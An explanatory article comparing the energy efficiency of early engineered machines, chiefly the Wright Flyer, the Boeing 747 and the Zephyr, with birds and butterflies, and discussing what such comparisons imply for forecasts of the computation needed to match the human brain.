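# How engineered machines compared with evolved organisms when they first matched them

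## Why compare machines with organisms?

Engineers have built machines for many jobs that animals and plants were already doing, such as flying, running, swimming, pumping blood, detecting light, and storing the energy of sunlight. One can therefore compare how much flying, pumping, or energy storage a machine and an organism each deliver for what they consume. One can also ask how the first machine to do a job compared with the organism, and how quickly later machines improved.

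The wandering albatross, which has the longest wings of any living bird, is estimated to move mass about 50 times as efficiently as the Wright Flyer of 1903, the first successful aeroplane. One of the Flyer's first flights covered 260 metres in 59 seconds, and AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) estimates that it burned 25 to 55 kilojoules of fuel energy each second. The aircraft weighed 274 kg empty and 338 kg at most, so one joule of petrol moved between 22 and 61 grams through one metre, an efficiency of 0.022 to 0.061 kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). An albatross in flight uses about 0.05 kilojoules a second and covers an average of 12 metres of ground in that time, from which Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, derived 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J. The middle values in AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs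 relative to natural ones?* are 0.042 for the aeroplane and 2.2 for the bird.

That factor is less certain than it looks, because both speeds are distance over the ground divided by time, with no correction for wind. A headwind makes an aeroplane look less efficient than it is, and the albatross gets much of its speed from favourable winds rather than its own energy. A bird that flaps is probably a fairer comparison. The bar-tailed godwit flies 11,000 km from Alaska to New Zealand in about eight days without landing, and Hedenström (2010), in *Extreme Endurance Migration*, calculated that it burns roughly 0.42% of its body mass per hour during the flight. If all of that is fat, at about 38 megajoules per kilogram, the godwit manages about 0.36 kg·m/J, which is still eight or nine times the aeroplane's figure.

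Forecasters of artificial intelligence took an interest in comparing machines with organisms because the brain is their only working example of general intelligence. Nobody knows in advance how much computation a machine needs to do everything a person can do, so Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both built early forecasts around the date when computer hardware would match the brain's estimated computation. Such forecasts need to be corrected for how efficient the first human designs usually are compared with organisms. If they usually do a job with less than the organism uses, the brain's figure is an upper limit, but if they usually need a hundred times more, a forecast that ignores this will give too early a date.

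AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, began its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* to find out how the two compare. Ajeya Cotra drew on a survey of such comparisons by the AI researcher Paul Christiano when choosing an assumption for her 2020 forecast of transformative AI (AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution). As Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, she assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, in case "digital brains" are less efficient than ours.

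How much a tenfold difference in required computation changes a forecast depends on how fast the supply of computation grows. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander judged that Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, no longer seemed plausible. He traced most of the error to progress in algorithms, which lets developers train an equally good model with less computation. Cotra had expected gains of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was nearer 200%. With hardware and spending included, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, where her model implied about 3.6-fold. At 3.6-fold growth, a machine that needs ten times the brain's computation arrives a little under two years later than one that needs only as much as the brain. At 10.7-fold growth, the delay is about one year. The correction still matters, but a tenfold error in it shifts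 a forecast by less time than it seemed to in 2020.

### Efficiency, power and computation

Efficiency is useful output per unit of some input, so a figure means little unless both are specified. The albatross is about 50 times as efficient as the Flyer in mass times distance per joule, but 1,300 to 3,000 times as efficient in distance per joule, which gives no credit for the weight carried and so favors the much lighter bird.

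Power is the rate of using energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Hedenström put the godwit's power in mid-flight at 11.4 watts, about that of a small light bulb. Over eight days this adds up to nearly 8 megajoules, as much energy as the Flyer would have burned in two and a half to five minutes.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a machine that is 2 OOM worse than an animal is a hundred times worse. The gap between the Flyer and the albatross is about 1.7 OOM. The unit is useful for estimates that are uncertain by factors of ten, such as most estimates about the brain.

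Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A computer stores a floating-point number as a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, and each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers counts as one FLOP. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives two machines of that year as reference points. The V100, a processor that sold for around $10,000, ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at about 4×10^17 FLOP/s.

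FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures the rate at which it is done, so they differ as energy and power do. ResNet-152, a program that recognises images, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more. A brain's speed is therefore directly relevant to forecasting the computing power needed to run a machine of similar ability, but forecasting the computation needed to create one requires further assumptions.

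Carlsmith, a researcher with a background in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He thought it less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is required. The two figures are six orders of magnitude apart, and he warns readers not to put much weight on any of his numbers. He also stresses that his methods estimate how much computation would be enough, which may be more than the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may be very different from the brain's. The record of aeroplanes, engines and cameras might help to fill this gap.

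### How evolution and engineers arrive at a design

In evolution, mutations alter organisms slightly, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. Every intermediate form has to survive and breed, so a lineage cannot pass through a bad design on its way to a good one. Evolution is also slow. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1%, which needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in ten thousand people to half the population. A mutation with a 10% advantage needs 92 generations.

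Organisms also have to make their own materials from food at roughly body temperature. Genes encode proteins, and proteins work in water with rather weak chemical forces. Some bacteria can form microscopic crystals of metal, but organisms have no way of joining them into a solid piece.

Natural selection favors traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, so efficient flight matters only as far as it leads to more surviving young. A bird must also feed, heal, escape predators and grow from an egg, and these demands sometimes conflict with those of flight. Before a long migration, for example, shorebirds shrink their digestive organs, which are extra weight in flight, although they will have to eat again after landing.

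Engineers can work backwards from a goal to a design, and they can discard a bad idea entirely. The Wrights dropped the flapping wing instead of improving it. In Live Science's *The Flaws of Human Flight*, aerospace engineering professor Sergey Shkarayev says flapping is so complex that people found it easier to use fixed wings, as birds do when they soar, and add a propeller. The Flyer could also burn petrol, which holds about 45 megajoules per kilogram, in a metal engine made partly with other people's tools, and it did not have to grow or reproduce.

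Engineers can also aim at one chosen quantity, and in a first machine that quantity is often not efficiency. Leonard Hobbs, a historian of the Wrights' engines, found no comprehensive data on their fuel consumption and suspected that the early flights were too short for fuel economy to matter much. If he is right, the factor of 50 compares the albatross with the Flyer on something the Wrights were hardly trying to improve. The comparison is still fair, since forecasters want to know how first machines actually turn out, but a poor first figure is weak evidence about what the engineers of the day could have achieved had they tried.

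Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that evolution typically produces complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work almost as well for human purposes. On this view, the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build, because a useful machine does not need to be as efficient. The Wright Flyer fits his argument because it flew despite being far less efficient than a bird.

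These comparisons don't show whether engineering or evolution is better overall. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky lists wheels, steel, rockets, transistors and nuclear power plants among the things that put human technology far ahead of biology, but he also concedes that nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly.

### Why evolved designs leave room for improvement

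Bostrom and Sandberg wrote about human enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes and other interventions that would raise a healthy person's abilities above normal. They start from a sceptical question they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? They offer three kinds of answer, and each has some bearing on machines.

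One reason to compare machines with organisms is that the trade-offs that shaped organisms have changed. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. Where food was scarce, a brain that used even more energy would have been dangerous, so selection balanced the benefits of thinking against the need for food. People who can buy food at any hour might benefit from a brain that uses more energy. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a computer on the electricity grid, which does not have to find food.

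Another answer, which they call value discordance, is that people want something other than what selection rewards. They give the example of a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could convert the latest BMW into a crude device that collects rain better than the original car. Likewise, an engineer who cares only about moving cargo through the air can give up everything else a bird does, and may build a machine that carries cargo better than a bird.

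The last answer is that evolution cannot reach some useful designs. No animal has diamond tooth enamel or a titanium skeleton, however useful these might be, because proteins cannot make them. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy released by the chemical reaction that powers most enzymes. Bostrom and Sandberg also count high-performance silicon chips among the things evolution cannot make. Having to evolve in small steps can be an obstacle as well. Losing the appendix would probably have helped our ancestors, who could die when it became infected. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a large one, so gradual shrinking makes matters worse, whereas a surgeon can remove the whole organ at once.

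They add that this last argument requires showing that evolution could not produce the *effect*, not just that it could not use a particular means. Animals cannot grow titanium, but they do grow bone, so the lack of titanium does not by itself prove that their skeletons are poor.

The argument applies unevenly to machines. Bostrom and Sandberg are mostly concerned with adjusting an organism that already works, and they note that fitting a car with new wheels is much easier than building one from scratch. The inventor of a first machine has to build from scratch. Bostrom and Sandberg's reasons therefore support the expectation that engineers, given the right materials, can eventually beat organisms on some chosen quantity, but are much less useful for predicting the first attempt.

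Some people doubt that evolution leaves much room for improvement. In a comment that opens the forum discussion *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, Jacob Cannell claims that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, in which no property can improve without another getting worse. His examples are cells that operate close to the Landauer limit (the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information), eyes that can detect single photons, and the brain, which he says is near several physical limits. The comment includes no measurements, and the person who raised the question was unsure how the Landauer limit, which concerns computation, could apply to cells other than nerve cells.

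Even if Cannell is right, a Pareto-optimal design can be worse on any single property than a rival that sacrifices the others, as an aeroplane sacrifices the ability to heal. A rival made of materials that biology cannot use does not face the same trade-offs. Cannell's claim is strongest for the brain's energy use. If the brain uses close to the physical minimum, early AI systems are unlikely to be more energy-efficient, but we still wouldn't know how many FLOP/s they need.

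## What should be compared, and when has a machine caught up?

A machine can catch up with an organism in two senses. It reaches task parity when it first does the same job about as well, regardless of the resources it uses. It reaches efficiency parity when it first produces as much output per unit of energy, or another specified input, as the organism does. For AI, task parity would mean working as well as a person, and efficiency parity would mean getting as much done per FLOP as a brain does.

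A machine can do an animal's job nearly two centuries before it matches the animal's efficiency. By 1712 Thomas Newcomen's steam engine could pump water out of a mine, as horses did, but engineers did not build an engine that turned fuel into work as efficiently as muscle until near the end of the nineteenth century.

Machines can also match an organism's efficiency before they can match its abilities. Wilson (1973), in *Bicycle Technology*, calculated that a cyclist uses about 0.15 calories to move each gram of body weight one kilometre, a fifth of what a walker uses. Cycling on smooth roads already took less energy than walking in the nineteenth century, long before any machine could follow a walker up a rocky path.

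Both dates depend on how one describes the job. The Wright Flyer reached task parity with birds in 1903 if the job is to take off under power and land safely. But it flew only 260 metres, so it was far from parity if the job is to cross an ocean without landing, as the godwit does.

### The five questions that AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts published its plan for comparing evolved and engineered designs on 24 December 2019. It listed 32 candidate jobs, from hovering and jumping to liver function and adhesiveness. For each job the researchers meant to collect the best design from each side, with figures for the engineered ones over time, and then to ask:

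1. How long do engineers take to reach half the performance of evolution's best design, to match it, to double it, and so on?
2. What does the curve of engineers' performance look like around the point where they first match evolution?
3. How efficient, per unit of energy or mass, are the first machines that match evolution's performance, compared with evolution's best designs?
4. Once engineers have matched the performance, how long do they take to find a design that is also more efficient?
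5. How similar in design are the first equally good machines to evolution's best?

The more similar the answers were across jobs, the more strongly AI Impacts would expect AI to follow the same pattern. According to the project page, the work is still in progress and has no results, although the group did finish its study of flight.

The third question bears most directly on AI forecasts and is among the easier ones to answer. It needs one figure for the first machine and one for the organism, and rough figures for both exist for many jobs. Where there are also figures for later machines, we can answer the fourth question too. The fifth has to be answered in words, since there is no agreed scale for how much an aeroplane resembles a bird. The first can be partly answered where good dates exist. The second requires a series of measurements from before and after parity, which few technologies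 have, so it mostly stays open.

### Cost of transport

Many of the jobs on the list involve moving, and biologists and engineers have independently settled on nearly the same measure for it. Tucker (1973), in *Bird metabolism during flight*, defined the cost of transport as the least energy an animal needs to carry a unit of its weight over a unit of distance:

cost of transport = E / (m × g × d) = P / (m × g × v)

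Here E is the energy used, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and d the distance. In the second form, P is power and v is speed. The units cancel, and lower is better. A cost of transport of 1 means that moving something one metre horizontally takes as much energy as lifting it one metre with perfect efficiency.

AI Impacts' unit, kg·m/J, uses mass instead of weight and has energy in the denominator. Multiplying by 9.81 and taking the reciprocal converts it to energy per unit of weight and distance. The Wright Flyer's 0.042 kg·m/J becomes 0.41, and the reciprocal is 2.4. The table below applies this conversion to the middle values in AI Impacts' flight study.

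| | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Cost of transport | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 0.49 | 350,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.0021 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 0.046 | 240 |

### A jumbo jet and a butterfly

The Boeing 747-400, a passenger plane from 1987, achieves about three times the monarch butterfly's mass times distance per joule. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (2020) starts from fuel use of 10.77 kg per kilometre on a medium-haul flight, or 474 megajoules per kilometre. The plane's weight on that flight is unknown, so the estimate runs from 0.39 kg·m/J for an empty plane (184 tonnes) to 0.83 kg·m/J at the maximum take-off weight (397 tonnes). An independent calculation from basic physics in the University of British Columbia's *Air Transport* gives some support,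 at about 1.5 megajoules per tonne per kilometre, or 0.67 kg·m/J.

The evidence for the butterfly's figure is much weaker. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) estimates that a 600-milligram monarch achieves 0.065 to 0.36 kg·m/J, but describes the estimates as very rough and based on "confusing information from a small number of papers". The butterfly's highest estimate is only just below the aeroplane's lowest.

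The result reverses when the comparison is distance per kilojoule. One kilojoule, the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry, would take a monarch butterfly at least 100 km and a 747 about two millimetres. Using the middle values, the butterfly travels about 170 million times as far.

The disagreement comes entirely from weight, because a 747 is about 480 million times as heavy as a monarch butterfly. If 480 million monarchs flew a kilometre, they would use about 1,400 megajoules, three times as much as the aeroplane. The aeroplane therefore uses less energy to move tonnes of cargo, but a butterfly uses less to carry a single grain of pollen.

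For most vehicles, mass times distance is closer to what people want, but it still counts the mass of the aeroplane itself. In *What Price Speed* (1950), the engineers Gabrielli and von Kármán wrote that the real measure of economy would count only the useful load, but they used gross weight because figures for the load were hard to get. Most later comparisons have also used gross weight, which favors machines that weigh a lot and carry little.

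### Whole systems and their inputs

A comparison can also go wrong by setting part of a machine against a whole animal. The University of British Columbia's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* shows that an airliner that glides 20 metres forward for every metre it descends has a cost of transport of 0.05. That is about the same as an albatross's, but it covers only the airframe. The engines turn only about a third of the fuel's energy into useful work, so the complete aeroplane has a cost of transport of about 0.15.

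Animals show the same effect. *Models and the scaling of energy costs for locomotion* (Alexander, 2005) compares the mechanical work that running animals do with the energy they obtain from food. Per kilogram and metre, the mechanical work is about the same for animals of all sizes, but the food energy falls steeply as animals get heavier, so measuring mechanical work alone would miss the difference. By these figures, the muscles of a 100-kg runner are about 17 times as efficient as those of a 10-gram one. Alexander thought that springy tendons, which return energy at each step, could explain some of this, but that most of it must be a real difference between muscles.

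A comparison also needs to measure the input the same way for machines and organisms. Gabrielli and von Kármán divided a vehicle's installed power by the product of its weight and top speed, and called the result specific resistance. It has the same form as the cost of transport, but it uses the power an engine can deliver instead of the fuel it burns. "For curiosity's sake" they added some living vehicles, including a 155-pound man who delivers 0.084 horsepower while walking at 3 miles per hour, which gives a specific resistance of about 0.07. Wilson's walker, who spends 0.75 calories per gram per kilometre, has a cost of transport of 0.32. Both figures are reasonable, but they differ almost fivefold because the first is based on the work muscles deliver and the second on the energy in food.

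A power station that burns fuel often loses half or more of the energy as heat. A battery-powered machine charged from such a station looks at least twice as efficient if its energy use is counted from the battery instead of from the fuel. Counting from the battery is better for judging the machine's design, and counting from the fuel is better for judging how much fuel the job takes.

It also matters whether the count includes energy the animal would have used anyway. When mammals run on a treadmill, their energy use rises in a straight line with speed, but the line starts above zero. Schmidt-Nielsen (1972), in *Locomotion*, subtracted the starting value and treated the slope as the net energy used for running. He considered the total equally correct for other purposes, such as working out how far a migrating bird can fly, because its fat reserves must fuel its whole body. A machine that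 can be switched off between trips has no resting metabolism, so using the total makes the comparison less favorable to the animal.

None of these figures include the energy needed to make the animal or machine. An animal builds and repairs itself from the food it eats, whereas mining the materials for an aeroplane and building it use energy before its first flight.

### Which animal?

Larger animals use less energy per kilogram to travel a given distance. Schmidt-Nielsen found that the net energy used in running, per gram and kilometre, is proportional to body mass raised to the power −0.40. Alexander cites later measurements on a wider range of mammals and birds that gave −0.32. With the later exponent, an animal 1,000 times as heavy as another uses about a ninth as much energy per kilogram to run one metre.

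A 100-kg machine that matches a mouse has therefore achieved much less than one that matches a deer. But some machines have no organism of similar size to be compared with. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kg, so a 747 has no natural counterpart, and extending the trend to its weight would be unreliable. In Alexander's example of how such an extension fails, extending the running data to elephants implies that their muscles are more than 100% efficient.

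Size also helps machines. Schmidt-Nielsen estimated that a large jet used about as much energy per unit of weight as a horse, a car about twice as much, and an economical long-distance freighter as little as a tenth as much. Wilson ranked the cyclist "No. 1 among moving creatures and machines", but on Schmidt-Nielsen's numbers the freighter used only about a third as much energy as the cyclist, so the cyclist comes first only if ships are left out.

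Energy use also depends on how an animal moves. Among animals of the same size, swimming fish use the least energy to cover a given distance, flying animals use more, and running animals use the most. Water supports a fish's weight, while a runner has to hold itself up as well as push itself forward. In Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature's Most Efficient Traveler*, the physiologist Tyson Hedrick says bicycles "make being on land more like swimming" because they support the rider and can coast.

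Some animals are much better than others at the same job. A mallard spends nearly 20 times as much energy on swimming as a salmon of the same size would, and a human swimmer spends about 30 times as much as expected for a fish of human size. The albatross's figure is about six times the godwit's. An author who wants to make the first machines look good can nearly always find a poor enough animal to compare them with, which is a reason to use the best animal and to say how typical it is.

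### Speed

Faster vehicles usually use more energy to move a given weight a given distance. Gabrielli and von Kármán plotted the specific resistance of single vehicles, including ships, cars and aeroplanes, against their top speeds, and found that the lowest value achieved rose roughly in proportion to speed. Ships were the most economical at low speeds, land vehicles at medium speeds and aircraft at high speeds. On this view, a vehicle that uses twice as much energy as an animal but goes four times as fast may be the better design.

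Aircraft can be exceptions to the rule because they have to hold themselves up. Airliners went from about 200 to 360 miles per hour while the work needed to move a given weight a given distance fell. Alexander explains that as a flier goes faster, the power needed to push air downwards and stay up falls, while the power needed to overcome drag on the wings and body rises. Fliers therefore have one speed that uses the least power, which suits staying in the air, and a higher one that uses the least energy per metre, which suits travelling. Tucker's definition of cost of transport uses the higher speed.

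Comparing animals at the same speed would also be unfair. Heglund and Taylor (1988), in *Speed and stride frequency and energy cost per stride*, found that a horse's preferred trotting and galloping speeds are about nine times those of a mouse, so at any one speed at least one of them would be moving in a way it normally avoids. It seems better to compare each animal and machine at its own most economical speed and to report those speeds. A godwit averages about 57 km/h over its long flight, and a 747 cruises at about 900 km/h.

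A claim that machines are worse than animals also needs a date, because machines keep improving while animals barely change over a century. By 2004, sea, land and air vehicles had all moved below the limit that Gabrielli and von Kármán drew in 1950, according to Ingenia's *What Price Speed – Revisited* (2005).

### Free energy from wind and sun

Like the albatross, the monarch gets energy from the wind, which can be most of the total, and AI Impacts did not count it for either animal. The University of Toronto's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99* reports that a monarch uses about 24 times as much energy flapping as soaring or gliding by one estimate, and 28 to 31 times as much by another. AI Impacts' lowest estimate for the monarch assumes that it soars half the time. With the same inputs, a monarch that flapped all the way would achieve about 0.06 kg·m/J, and the 747's lead would grow from threefold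 to tenfold.

One can check such figures against the lift-to-drag ratio, the newtons of lift that a wing or aircraft produces for each newton of drag. In steady level flight through still air, lift equals weight and the flier must do work against drag, so the cost of transport cannot be lower than 1 divided by this ratio. The albatross's 0.046 would need a ratio of at least 22, even if its muscles wasted no energy. If they turned a quarter of their energy into work, as Schmidt-Nielsen assumed for dolphins, it would need a ratio of about 86, and the best gliders ever built reach only about 70. Most of the albatross's advantage over the godwit therefore probably comes from wind.

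The same check casts doubt on the largest number in the flight study. AI Impacts gives the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, 111.7 kg·m/J, or a cost of transport of 0.0009. This would need a lift-to-drag ratio above 1,000, so the figure almost certainly leaves out most of the energy the aircraft gets from sunlight. The study's conclusion depends on this figure. When AI Impacts announced the finished study in *flights of wonder*, it wrote that "Evolution mostly won". After adding the Zephyr in 2022, it concluded that engineers had beaten evolution on mass times distance per joule.

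### Rules for the comparisons

The same rules apply to each of the technologies that follow, as far as the evidence allows.

- State the job and the level of performance before giving a date for task parity.
- Name the output and the input every time. For travel, use the cost of transport.
- Compare a whole machine with a whole organism, or a component with the matching organ, and never mix the two.
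- For animals, count food energy. For machines, count fuel, or electricity as delivered, and say which.
- Treat manufacturing energy separately from running energy.
- Use the best organism for the job, and add one of similar size where there is one.
- Let each side go at its most economical speed, and mention any large difference.
- Count sunlight when collecting it is the job. Otherwise say when wind or sunlight has done part of the work.
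- Treat a gap of less than about threefold as a tie unless the estimates are unusually good, since the high and low estimates for a single animal can differ by more than that.

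## How much energy did the first aeroplanes use compared with birds and insects?

AI Impacts finished its comparison of evolved and engineered designs only for flight. Ronny Fernandez, the study's main author, chose the entries informally. He began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, picking the two animals because they are known for long flights and have quite different bodies. The three were surprisingly close on mass times distance per joule, so he looked for machines built to save fuel. He added the Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel; the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol; and a paramotor, which is a paraglider with a motor and propeller on the pilot's back. The study also includes several ordinary aeroplanes, "for reasons that are now obscure".

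Where an input was uncertain, Fernandez made one estimate from the most favourable values and another from the least favourable. The two always differed by less than a factor of ten. The table shows his main ranges converted to cost of transport.

| | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.022–0.061 | 1.7–4.6 |
| Wright Model B (1910) | 0.036–0.12 | 0.85–2.8 |
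| Vickers Vimy, a bomber (1917) | 0.081–0.25 | 0.41–1.3 |
| P-51 Mustang, a fighter (1940) | 0.25–0.50 | 0.20–0.41 |
| Gossamer Albatross (1979) | 0.19–0.46 | 0.22–0.54 |
| Boeing 747-400 (1987) | 0.39–0.83 | 0.12–0.26 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (2003) | 0.086–0.16 | 0.64–1.2 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 0.28–1.6 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 0.034–0.073 |

By these figures, aeroplanes improved about fourteenfold between 1903 and 1987 but still fell short of the albatross. However, the figures for the Flyer and the albatross are not corrected for wind.

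### The Wright Flyer's energy budget

The Flyer's cost of transport depends on how fast it burned fuel, how much it weighed and how fast it flew.

Orville Wright worked out the 1903 engine's power in 1904. He turned its propellers with a newer engine, whose output he had already measured, and compared the result with how the original engine had turned them at Kitty Hawk. He arrived at 12.05 horsepower, or 9.0 kilowatts. Leonard Hobbs, the historian of the Wrights' engines, thought the true figure was probably slightly higher, since propellers tend to speed up once an aircraft is moving.

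Hobbs assumed that the engine turned 24.5% of the petrol's energy into work, and a fuel figure from Orville implies 23%. At 24.5%, delivering 9.0 kilowatts takes about 37 kilowatts of fuel. AI Impacts also found a 1904 newspaper report that the engine burned just under ten pounds of petrol an hour, or 55 kilowatts. The report gave the engine's power as 16 horsepower, which implies an efficiency of about 22%. The sources therefore differ on the engine's power output but give similar efficiencies.

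The study gives a range for the Flyer's mass, but the Flyer must have been close to its maximum of 338 kg because it had a pilot on board.

The speed matters most. AI Impacts used the speed over the ground, 4.4 metres per second, but the Flyer took off into a strong wind. In the telegram he sent home that day, Orville put the wind at 21 miles per hour and the average speed through the air at 31, or 13.9 metres per second. The Wrights could know this because the aircraft carried a stopwatch and, according to Wikipedia's *Wright Flyer*, an anemometer on a front strut that recorded the distance covered. With the speed through the air,

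cost of transport = P / (m × g × v) = 36,700 / (338 × 9.81 × 13.9) ≈ 0.8

Allowing for the headwind, the lowest and highest fuel estimates (25 and 55 kilowatts) give 0.5 and 1.2. The study's middle value was 2.4, so this correction makes the Flyer about three times as efficient.

This correction also removes the apparent improvement from the Flyer to the Model B. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright model B* used published flying speeds of 40 to 45 miles per hour, which wind does not affect. It assumed that the engine ran at its full 35 horsepower and guessed an efficiency of 15 to 30%. Its middle value of 1.3 is worse than the corrected value for the Flyer. The Model B may have needed less than full power to cruise, so it was probably no less efficient than the Flyer, but these figures cannot show that it was more efficient.

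About three quarters of the Flyer's energy left the engine as heat. The remaining 9 kilowatts had to push an aircraft weighing 3,300 newtons through the air at 13.9 metres per second, which is possible only if the lift-to-drag ratio was at least 5. The airliner in the University of British Columbia's example has a ratio of 20. A better airframe could have saved much of the Flyer's energy. A cyclist powered the Gossamer Albatross, with muscles that probably also turned about a quarter of their energy into work, but the middle value for its cost of transport is 0.32, well under half the Flyer's.

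### Animals that flap

An albatross uses only 2.35 times as much energy in flight as at rest, according to the measurements that Fernandez used. A monarch butterfly in active flight uses about 25 times its resting rate, by one measurement, so the albatross is clearly not staying up by muscle power. It uses dynamic soaring, climbing into the faster wind higher up and gliding back down, and it gains airspeed each time it crosses between the layers. It can also ride air that waves push upwards. Maywar, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note in *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* that the motion of the surrounding air or water profoundly affects how much energy an animal uses to fly or swim. The albatross's figure of 0.046 fairly measures how much food the bird needs for a journey over a windy ocean, but not how well it flies.

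The study's range for the albatross is also flawed because Fernandez's best estimate applies the same 50 watts to birds of 5.9 kg and 12.7 kg, which assumes that a bird twice as heavy uses no more power.

The godwit is a better test because it flaps across the Pacific. Hedenström estimated its energy use in flight rather than measuring it, assuming that the bird burns a fixed share of its current mass each hour. He calculated that share from its fuel load and flight time. Fat makes up 55% of young godwits' body mass when they leave Alaska, according to *Extreme endurance flights by landbirds crossing the Pacific Ocean*. Burning all of it in eight days works out to the 0.42% an hour mentioned earlier, or a cost of transport of 0.28 if the bird burns only fat.

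The estimate of 0.28 from the godwit's lost mass may be too high. Hedenström's figure for the bird's power in mid-flight, 11.4 watts, gives about 0.17 for a godwit halfway through its fuel, at roughly 425 grams. The two may differ because some of the lost mass is not fat and holds less energy. Both figures use speed over the ground, so a tailwind would make the bird seem more efficient than it is. A range of 0.17 to 0.28 seems reasonable, which makes the godwit three to five times as efficient as the Flyer. Speed doesn't explain the difference, because the Flyer flew at about 50 km/h and the godwit at about 57.

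But the godwit is exceptional. Hedenström cites earlier estimates that songbirds and shorebirds lose 0.6 to 1.5% of their body mass per hour of flight. If the birds burned only fat and flew at the godwit's speed, these rates correspond to a cost of transport of 0.4 to 1.0. Small birds usually fly more slowly than a godwit, which would raise the figures. So the Wrights' first aeroplane was already about as efficient as an ordinary small bird.

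Wind-tunnel measurements also support this. In *Flight energetics of barn swallows across speeds*, Macías-Torres, Friman and colleagues (2026) flew barn swallows at 7.8 to 13.6 metres per second and measured both the energy the birds burned and the work they did on the air. To measure the energy burned, the researchers gave each bird a harmless dose of bicarbonate containing a heavy form of carbon. The faster a bird breathes out carbon dioxide, the faster the heavy carbon disappears from its breath. To measure the work, they tracked the movement of particles in the air of the bird's wake.

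The swallows were most efficient at 11 metres per second, when they turned 7% of their energy into work on the air. A flier with that efficiency needs a lift-to-drag ratio of about 18 to equal the Flyer's 0.8. An airliner's ratio is 20, and few people would expect a swallow's to come close. The 7% is low partly because it includes the bird's resting metabolism. A comparison of level flight with a gentle climb gave an estimate of 27% for the efficiency of the extra work alone, but the 95% confidence interval, from −2% to 56%, is too wide for the estimate to be very informative.

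A bird crossing an ocean probably uses less energy per hour than measurements from short wind-tunnel flights suggest. *Energy Expenditure and Metabolic Changes of Free-Flying Migrating Northern Bald Ibis* describes tame ibises that followed an ultralight aircraft for between one and almost four hours. The longer they flew, the less energy they used per hour.

The monarch has a higher cost of transport than the Flyer when it flaps. Before including soaring, AI Impacts estimated about 1.2 for slow cruising at 5 metres per second and about 2.1 for vigorous flapping at 11 metres per second. Both figures are based on the energy use of a different butterfly, because Fernandez could not find a figure for the monarch. The University of Toronto page reports a separate calculation that gives them some support. By that calculation, a flapping monarch burns 4 milligrams of fat an hour at 22 °C, which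 comes to about 1.4 at cruising speed.

### A bird as heavy as the Flyer

The Flyer weighed about 800 times as much as a godwit in mid-flight, and larger animals generally use less energy per kilogram to travel a given distance. One could therefore argue that the Flyer should be compared with a hypothetical bird of its own weight, 338 kg.

A crude version of the calculation uses the two flapping animals above. The 425-gram godwit is about 700 times as heavy as the 0.6-gram monarch, and its cost of transport is between a ninth and a sixth of the monarch's. If the same trend held for another 800-fold increase in mass, a bird as heavy as the Flyer would have a cost of transport of 0.02 to 0.05, and the Flyer's would be 16 to 40 times as high.

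But no such bird could exist. If its muscles wasted three quarters of their energy, it would need a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 80, more than the best gliders reach. A more believable giant bird, with ordinary muscles and the airliner's ratio of 20, would have a cost of transport of 0.2. The Flyer's was four times that, so comparing it with this bird gives about the same result as comparing it with the godwit.

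The Spirit of Butts' Farm weighed a few kilograms, as little as a large bird, and its designers cared about almost nothing except fuel efficiency. The middle estimate of its cost of transport was still 0.85, about the same as the Flyer's a century earlier and three to five times the godwit's.

### The energy missing from the Zephyr

Until AI Impacts added the solar-powered Zephyr to its list, the most efficient machine on it was the 747, and the albatross was about two to eight times as efficient as that. The Zephyr, which has a 25-metre wingspan, appeared to be 50 times as efficient as the albatross, measured by mass times distance per joule.

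AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) gives the aircraft's efficiency as 111.7 kg·m/J. The aircraft carries 24 kg of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, so one full charge holds 10.4 kilowatt-hours. Dividing the 56,000 km it flew in 2022 by that charge gives 1,490 metres per kilojoule, and multiplying by its mass of 75 kg gives the final figure.

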